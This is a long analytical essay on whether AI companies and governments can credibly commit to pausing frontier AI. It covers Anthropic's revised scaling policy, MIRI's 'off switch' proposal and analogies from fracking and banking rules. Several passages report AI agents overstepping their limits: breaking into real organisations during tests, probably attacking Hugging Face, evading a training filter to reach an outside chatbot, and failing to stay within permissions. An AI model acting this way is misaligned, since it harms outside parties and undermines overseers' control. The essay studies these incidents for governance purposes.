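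Many people distrust AI companies' requests for an antitrust waiver to halt together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call such a request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Their suspicion is more justified for a joint training halt than for a joint service halt. In a training halt, the leading companies would keep selling their current models, save money on research and worry less about being overtaken. In a service halt, they would all lose revenue from the first day, which no ordinary cartel would choose. An exemption could therefore cover only halts that an outside body triggers, with a fixed expiry date and no discussion of prices. The companies shouldn't choose the trigger either because, as aicentral points out, a company that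 helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it.

A legal requirement avoids most of these difficulties. When a regulator orders every developer in a country to stop, they stop without making an agreement with each other, and none has to fear being the only one in that country to pause. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a law, even if the law would reduce competition between them. Amodei wrote in September that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

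### What the 2026 proposals promise

Amodei's two essays are the most prominent recent proposals from a developer, and in them he asks more of governments and other companies than he promises on Anthropic's behalf. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic only to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies and to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

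Rivals promised even less. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match the access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", which endorsed no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would halt releases but leave the most capable models in use inside the companies.

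In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced measures Anthropic had taken alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will delay further if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. It is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which its researchers won't use that model to make the next generation more capable.

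Amodei asked legislators for much stronger measures. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before any frontier company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He leaves the thresholds to an expert agency and suggests no values.

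Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose. This is to be expected from the payoff table, since a company can tolerate a short delay by itself, especially if it is ahead, but wants a long one to bind its rivals too. Neither essay contains a promise to halt if rivals halt, though such a promise would put Anthropic at little disadvantage if nobody accepted it. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and presents the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The January condition resembles a restart condition, but Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met the condition.

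Amodei makes one conditional promise. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because the condition is the company's own belief, outsiders can't tell when it has been met. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he now believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong.

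The evaluators may prove more useful for reciprocity than the delays. If every developer had them, each could learn whether its rivals were pausing, which would raise p without requiring companies to open their research to each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that limits on frontier development can be set in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But thezvi finds that companies have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Rivals must also trust the evaluators. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A competitor deciding whether to stay paused might discount Accenture's findings because the firm has so much to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

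### An off switch first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, wants governments to build the means of halting before they agree to halt. MIRI's *Summary* of its research calls this an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere and checking that nobody has secretly restarted them. Governments could build it together even if they disagree about the danger.

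MIRI thinks an AI disaster might persuade governments to use the switch for a short pause, but it cautions that they may get no such warning and could act sooner. The United States could pause alone if it were confident that other countries' AI wasn't yet a threat, then use its pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI considers a joint international pause safer and politically more realistic. Governments could use the short pause to prepare a long moratorium on frontier development that could still allow narrow systems, such as those for medical research.

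The plan therefore has a mechanism and a preferred outcome but no definite trigger, so governments would have to decide after an accident whether it was serious enough to justify a halt. The draft treaty discussed earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids that decision by setting limits from the start. A compromise between these approaches could name a triggering event, such as an AI agent from either country breaking into computers in a third. Both countries would then stop all training runs above an agreed size within a week. Each side would need to be able to detect the event itself, because a state that wanted to avoid a halt could fail to report its own accidents.

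To verify a halt, MIRI proposes that governments monitor and restrict advanced chips, limit the publication of methods that make training cheaper, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. Chips are the easiest to check, because large numbers of them need buildings and power. MIRI considers chip controls promising while so few companies can make the chips, but warns that they will work much less well if the supply chain expands first. Limits on publication are harder to verify, because an inspector can see that a laboratory has stopped publishing papers but can't tell whether it is still developing new methods.

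States will probably find verification harder than companies do. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's public report, and no government would give a rival's inspectors the kind of access to its best models that METR had. Counting chips would expose fewer secrets, but it might be too slow. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden training run, they would have a 34% chance of finding it within four months. That is just above the one third that the simple model requires, but the run might be finished by then.

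A state could also enforce a limit without any promise, by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. MIRI rejects this option because it could lead to war and would still depend on each state seeing what the other was building. Agreements that give states access to each other's projects could make such threats less dangerous, and MIRI cites the START nuclear treaties and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as precedents.

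### Whether rivalry between states rules it out

Sceptics reply that states competing for power have too little to offer each other. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi reads this as an objection to pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The distinction matters because a conditional commitment never requires either country to pause alone, though it does require both to prefer a joint pause to a race. A government that expects to win might value racing at 3.5 rather than 1, and would then prefer it to a joint pause worth 3, even with perfect verification.

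The country that is behind may also suspect that a pause would preserve its rival's lead. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping controls on chip exports, so Beijing may see the offer as a request to stop in second place. The United States could instead ease the controls in stages as China allows more inspection, though China would keep the chips if the agreement later collapsed. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci argues that describing China as a grave danger makes reciprocal restraint harder to negotiate. He suggests talking instead about the losses that both sides fear, as American and Soviet negotiators did over nuclear weapons. But the study he relies on concerns public opinion rather than the views of the leaders who would sign an agreement.

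In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China catching up was overblown. They expected American pauses to be short and chip controls to slow Chinese developers, and they believed those developers had less reason to build frontier models because they feared their own government. The argument about developers' incentives looks weaker now, since some American customers turned to Chinese models when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. The argument that pauses would be short doesn't support the long moratorium that MIRI wants.

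The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is some evidence against the bleakest view. During the Chinese president's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his November essay. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick message that its developer was shutting it down might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. The two governments could later use the same hotline to tell each other that a treaty's trigger had occurred.

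A hotline doesn't oblige either government to stop anything, and it carries only what the sender chooses to report, so sceptics could still doubt that either country would halt a valuable project. An agreement to let each other count the chips in even a few large data centres would be much stronger evidence against that view, because both countries would be revealing something they would rather keep secret.

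The United States also has to be able to keep its side of a bargain. If China offered tomorrow to pause training whenever the United States did, the president would have to rely on untested emergency powers or the goodwill of a few companies to halt training at home. This is a good reason to build at least the domestic part of MIRI's off switch early, even if a global moratorium is unlikely or unwise.

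## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments to pause

Companies' past conduct gives some indication of how far a president could rely on their goodwill. Anthropic's record is the most useful because the company made the clearest promise to pause, published every version of the text, and then withdrew the promise.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or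 delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could put the required measures in place.

The policy also set conditions for pausing and resuming training. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold about a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model just under the threshold could grow fourfold before the next test without becoming dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold before the next level's security was ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would resume only once the security was in place. Anthropic's own staff would run and interpret the tests.

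Anthropic's promise mainly covered halting training and releases. During a pause, its partners would keep the models they already had. If a model in use proved more dangerous than expected, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for the smallest additional safeguards that would let existing customers continue using it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Its fixed bills for chips and servers have since made that promise much harder to keep.

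Anthropic could revise the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep the company to its public mission. It had to publish any change before acting on it, and it expected most changes to be incremental. It said it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. But it said in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

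Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable of them.

### How the promise changed before 2026

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opened by describing itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also broadened the exception to that commitment. A footnote, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. To do so, the company would have to admit how high the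 overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This exception was close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason was sensible: the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. But a company that sets its own deadlines can always respond to lateness by extending them. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin because researchers could not yet predict capabilities well enough to calculate one.

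In March 2025 Anthropic abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. It activated its third-level safeguards two months later. The March revision also added thresholds for more dangerous capabilities, so the change was less of a retreat than its timing suggests. The 2025 text was firmer than the original about models already in use, committing Anthropic to replace a model with a less capable one if it could not quickly reduce the risk.

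Anthropic's activation of safeguards in May 2025 is the best evidence that its policy worked. The company could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it treated the threshold as crossed. It didn't need to pause because the safeguards were ready. An if-then commitment can succeed without causing a pause, so the absence of pauses before 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic broke its commitment. On the public record, it admitted small lapses in testing but never continued past a threshold that required it to stop.

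### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, the old policy required protection against theft by state-backed hackers for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, while the new one recommends it to the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

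Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that the rewrite also reversed Anthropic's default. Before, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place instead of the strong ones.

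An appendix still contains some conditional promises to pause. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise if at least one close competitor is careless or secretive, which is the case it says it is worried about.

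On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. In doing so it also met the appendix's test for a highly capable model, at least as the July version of the policy defines one. OpenAI is close behind or ahead, so Anthropic can hardly claim clear evidence that it has no competition. It would also struggle to show that all its competitors have contained the risk. The surviving promises therefore probably require no delay, even though models now have the capabilities those promises concern.

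The company revised the policy four more times between April and July. The first revision clarified that the company might pause even where the appendix doesn't require it to. In the July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This states an intention but adds no obligation, since any company is free to pause. A more substantial change later in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and approve the reviewers, though the trust still can't veto changes to the policy.

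In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if those pose significant additional risks. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement, though they note that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

### The dispute over the change

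Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that people should have expected a new kind of safety policy to change fundamentally, and that bringing about a voluntary pause was never one of its main purposes. He valued it more as a way to make staff finish safeguards on time and to give legislators practices they could copy. The 2023 text partly supports him, because it included a procedure for revision. But readers who had been told to expect mostly incremental changes had little reason to expect the company to remove the central promise. Karnofsky himself wishes the original had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment.

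Critics say Anthropic's employees strengthened the impression that the pause was binding. When outsiders asked why they should trust the company, some employees reportedly answered that the policy tied it to the mast, like Ulysses. Some critics add that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but they can check Anthropic's public statements, which called the policy a commitment for more than two years. Williams and Freund conclude that the company failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

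Critics also argue that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can delete it. On this view, the policy always had an unwritten condition that Anthropic's leaders would still want to pause when the time came. In the earlier model of a promise, K is then small but not zero, since only the company's reputation is at stake. The pressure to meet the third level did lead Anthropic to develop filters that block dangerous requests, and Karnofsky thinks the company would have achieved less without that pressure.

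Anthropic (2026) also says that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too weak to do that.

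The ambiguity explains that disappointment well, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy already had a rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and it did so in 2025. But the next thresholds would have required far more expensive safeguards. On February 10, 2026, the company said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold when it rewrote the policy.

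The expense may also have distorted the company's judgement. Williams and Freund describe the concern that a company facing a pause has a strong incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Removing the penalty should make the company more candid, and some evidence suggests that it did. In November Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold, even though it had redefined that threshold several times during the year and could have kept arguing about it. But the consequences for the company were much milder than they would have been under the old policy.

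The most influential argument was probably that a lone pause would achieve little. Anthropic says that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Defenders add that a lone pause might look alarmist and help rivals raise money and recruit staff. Critics think it could be the most convincing warning a company could give, because it would be so expensive. Williams and Freund agree that a pause could have spurred others to act.

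Nobody has tested either prediction. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that customers quickly move to other suppliers, which supports the company's fear. The suspension provides little evidence about the value of a warning, because the government imposed it and Anthropic thought it was unjustified.

The damage to trust is easier to see. A company that dropped its best-known safety promise will find it harder to persuade people that it will keep the next one. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises, without publishing the reports that Anthropic added in return. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better to admit that it wouldn't than to leave a promise in place and use a footnote to get out of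 it when it becomes inconvenient.

That comparison leaves out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have promised to halt for sixty days after crossing a serious threshold, which would have limited its losses and still warned governments. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises, such as a minimum budget for the company's safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. Pledges that are easier to keep are less impressive, but companies are also less likely to abandon them.

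### How far competition explains it

Anthropic explains the change mostly by competition, and the new text is consistent with that. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is far enough ahead to keep its position despite the delay. A company that cared only about revenue would have no reason to make that promise, though it was also easy to make in a year when the leading companies were so close.

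The timing fits less well. The policy describes one developer pausing for safety while careless rivals overtake it, then says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Competition had not yet forced Anthropic to choose between its promise and its competitive position. The company changed the policy because it expected to face that choice soon, and it did so when the change would not look like an attempt to avoid a particular pause. The argument for committing early therefore also applies to withdrawing, since a company that expects a promise to become hard to keep can find it easiest to withdraw early.

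Some of the reasons are technical. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" for any company. A developer without competitors couldn't have met that standard either, but it could have waited until doing so became possible. Because of competition, Anthropic thought it couldn't wait.

Rivals are only part of what makes waiting expensive, however. Even if every developer stopped, Anthropic would give up the growth that its spending plans depend on, so the problem of time inconsistency can arise without a competitor. Knowing whether Anthropic would stop if all its rivals did would help separate the two explanations. In its policy, Anthropic promises to match the safety of careful competitors but doesn't say whether it would join them in a pause.

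California's SB 53 may have given Anthropic another reason for the rewrite, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This makes promises harder to break, but it also gives companies a reason to remove any promise they might later want to break. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, and there is no public evidence that this concern led to the rewrite. Other companies will face the same incentive, so legislators who want strong commitments would have to set a minimum standard as well as enforce whatever companies choose to write.

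Anthropic probably dropped the pause mainly because of competition. But competition doesn't explain why the company didn't adopt the less demanding promises that Williams and Freund suggest, which rivals could hardly have exploited.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised governments in Seoul that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

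The companies have mostly published the frameworks they committed to. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with frameworks by March 2026, although some of these joined the commitments later and some of the original sixteen had still not published one. The frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, which may be their most lasting effect.

The companies' promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't make safe has had much less effect. Each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether its safeguards are good enough and may revise both. The governments that received the promise attached no penalty to breaking it. Within a year, two of the most prominent companies had made keeping it depend on their competitors. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another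 developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had already adopted a similar clause.

It is hard to say whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul promise. The company could argue that it still won't accept risks it considers intolerable and has only changed how it assesses them. But if a company may move its threshold whenever it comes close to crossing it, nobody can show that it has broken the promise. None of the companies that halted work in 2026 seems to have cited the Seoul commitments as its reason.

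### The halts that took place

AI companies have stopped work several times, mostly for reasons they had not written down in advance. The table includes the government-ordered suspension in June and two routine product withdrawals, which are there because they show how customers react.

| When | What stopped | What led to it | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o | The updated model flattered users too much | Permanently, with an older version restored within days |
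| August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 | A few days for paying users |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Some internal work on GPT-6 Astra | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Not announced |
| August 2026 | Part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
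| August 2026 | Some of Anthropic's training and cyber tests | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| September 2026 | Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions | No end date |
| September 2026 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date |
| November 2026 | The start of Anthropic's next main training run | Unfinished safety and security work | At least six weeks |

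OpenAI's August halts came after it discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which gives agents many opportunities to try things their developers didn't intend. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Existing products continued to work.

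Anthropic's halt was similar. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. The halt covered only the kind of work that had gone wrong, and other training continued.

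OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts could be true, because a company that has just had several incidents may react more strongly to the next one.

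The pause was to end once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so the pause evidently stopped new releases for at most about two months. It may have trained much of that model before the pause began, so the launch is weak evidence of when training resumed.

In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests. This is the clearest example of a company giving up expected sales because of a safety result. Meta also said in September that it had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

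### Which halts followed a written rule

OpenAI's August restriction on GPT-6 Astra is the closest example of a conditional commitment to pause being carried out. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The threshold written in advance affected OpenAI's actions, although the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had probably made the company more cautious too.

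The same model shows how much such a threshold can change. OpenAI's first framework barred it from further developing a model that was still rated "critical" after safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers. This may satisfy an if-then commitment, because OpenAI found the capability and added safeguards. It satisfies the original promise only if the safeguards lower the risk enough, and OpenAI judges that itself.

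Most of the other halts followed incidents. Nobody appears to have written beforehand that an attack on another company would stop OpenAI's training for two weeks, or that an agent evading a filter would stop nearly all work on its best models. OpenAI had to decide how serious each event was, what to stop and for how long while it was still investigating. It decided quickly and accepted some losses, which suggests that a company will sometimes stop without a rule. Having fresh evidence might even have improved the decisions, since nobody writing a rule in 2023 would have mentioned agents consulting outside chatbots.

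Deciding to pause only after an incident had drawbacks, however. OpenAI first paused after another company had already disclosed an attack, and it paused again after further incidents showed that the first repairs were incomplete. Public attention was intense in both months. A company under less scrutiny, or one that discovered a similar incident before anyone else did, might not have paused. These pauses also had no conditions for restarting that outsiders could check.

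Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception, because it followed no single incident and came with a condition for ending it. But Anthropic chose to pause and chose for how long, whereas the old policy would have required the pause.

### Which halts affected paying customers

The safety halts that companies imposed on themselves in 2026 left existing products running. Customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra did not get it as expected, but they could keep using earlier models. The only long interruption to a paid service was the June suspension, which the government forced on Anthropic and which the company's own policy had not required.

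This is what the earlier model predicts if a service halt has a higher C than a training halt. A more favourable explanation is that most of the incidents began during training or evaluation, so stopping that work dealt with the source of the danger, and switching off ChatGPT would have achieved nothing. The record so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because no company has yet found a grave danger in a product that many customers depended on.

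The two GPT-4o episodes hint at what such a test would involve. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model excessively agreeable. This was easy because an earlier version was ready and users had complained about the new one. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to the older model complained, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed it for safety reasons, and developers could still use the model in their own software. But if complaints about a model's personality could reverse a decision so quickly, a company that withdrew a model three hundred hospitals relied on should expect far stronger pressure.

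### Stock-market listings and investors

Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, that pressure has also come from shareholders. More than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If it held back new models for half a year while rivals released theirs, more than $13.5 billion of sales a quarter would depend on customers' willingness to keep paying for older ones. Shareholders would see the effect in the next quarterly report. OpenAI, which is also expected to list, would face similar scrutiny.

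Investors bought shares on the stock exchange nine months after the February rewrite, so those purchases can't have directly caused it. But Anthropic already had large private investors, and critics point out that employees who supported the change would gain from a successful listing. Karnofsky has disclosed such a financial interest through his wife. A financial interest is a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute it. No public evidence shows that investors asked Anthropic to remove the pause.

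A listing may even make some promises firmer. Shareholders can sue a public company that misleads them, so a company that told them it would halt after a certain test result, and then ignored the result, would risk a lawsuit as well as damage to its reputation. In the earlier model, listing raises K along with C. Companies will probably respond by promising less, because a phrase such as "strongly consider pausing" is much safer to put in front of shareholders than a promise to stop.

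Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This gives them some legal protection if they halt, but doesn't require them to do so. The November delay, announced within weeks of the share sale, shows that a newly listed AI company can postpone a training run for safety reasons. However, the delay was only six weeks, and every model that customers were paying for stayed on sale.

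## How preset halts have fared in other fields

No AI company has yet had to choose between a written rule and a product that many customers relied on. Governments have faced similar choices in other fields, sometimes for decades. Four of their rules, on fracking, banks, the US budget and German borrowing, set a trigger and a consequence in advance, and people later wanted relief from each of them.

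### Britain's limit on fracking tremors

Fracking releases gas by pumping fluid underground to crack the rock, which can cause small earthquakes. In 2011 the company Cuadrilla set off a magnitude 2.3 tremor at Preese Hall in Lancashire. An 18-month national ban followed, according to the trade magazine E&P, while the government worked out a rule. Consultants working for Cuadrilla proposed stopping work at magnitude 1.7. As Drill or Drop (2018) recounts, the government's advisers objected that this limit would not have stopped work at Preese Hall before the 2.3 tremor. They recommended 0.5, which the energy secretary adopted in December 2012.

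Under the rule, a company that sets off a tremor above magnitude 0.5 while pumping must stop immediately and monitor the site for 18 hours, according to DeSmog's *Who Decides When Fracking Starts and Stops After an 'Earthquake'?* (2018). The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the Preese Hall tremor moved the ground about 60 times as much as one of magnitude 0.5. The British Geological Survey monitored tremors alongside the company, which made it hard to hide a tremor that required a halt.

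Cuadrilla began fracking at a second site, Preston New Road, in October 2018 and passed the limit within 12 days. By December 11 it had stopped work three times, according to Hart Energy, and three days later a magnitude 0.9 tremor stopped it again. After each tremor, the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, compared what had happened with Cuadrilla's approved plan and let the work continue.

Cuadrilla and another gas company, Ineos, campaigned to raise the limit. They had a reasonable argument, since people can't normally feel a tremor of 0.5 and part of Alberta in Canada let companies continue operating up to 4.0. In April 2019 the government's shale gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned after about six months, complaining that the limit amounted to a ban. Ben Edwards, a seismologist at the University of Liverpool who had advised the regulator, warned that a higher limit could lead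 to larger tremors after pumping stopped, though he thought they would probably be too small to do damage. The government kept the limit at 0.5.

On August 22, 2019, the industry's trade body said that only the extensive monitoring had picked up another tremor the day before (UK Onshore Oil and Gas' *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday* (2019)). Four days later, people in the area felt a magnitude 2.9 tremor, which moved the ground about 250 times as much as a tremor at the limit. Cuadrilla had stopped pumping more than two days earlier, so even a very cautious trigger, promptly obeyed, had not prevented it. An AI agent could cause a similar problem if it leaves programs running after its developer stops the model.

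The Oil and Gas Authority suspended work at the site, and in November the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England because nobody could reliably predict how large the tremors would be. The 2012 rule had required only short pauses, so the moratorium was a separate decision, which ministers made a few weeks before a general election. They said it would last until there was compelling new evidence, but did not specify what that evidence would be.

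In September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices, Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it about five weeks later, before any company had resumed fracking. The government lifted it when forgoing gas looked most expensive, as the earlier model of a promise would predict. Its restoration had more to do with the change of prime minister than with the design of the rule.

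### Closing American banks as their capital falls

American regulators in the 1980s often let failing banks stay open, hoping they would recover. The resulting crisis cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1991 Congress responded with a rule called prompt corrective action, which took away much of the regulators' freedom to wait.

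The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly what it would have left after paying its debts. The rule sorts banks into five categories, with stricter consequences at each step down. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to rebuild that capital. Once the most basic form of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days. They can take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees, and the exemption lapses after another 90 days unless they renew it.

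The financial crisis of 2008 was the rule's first serious test. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories and 270 of them failed, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). All 270 caused losses to the insurance fund, typically 27.7% of the bank's assets. The typical loss was 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the rule's process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

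Regulators had therefore carried out the rule hundreds of times without achieving much of what Congress wanted, mainly because capital is a late indicator. A bank's loans go bad before it records the losses, and by the time its capital is low it may be past saving. In early 2008, before most of the failures, loans that were no longer being properly repaid made up 4.5% of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1.25% at similar healthy banks.

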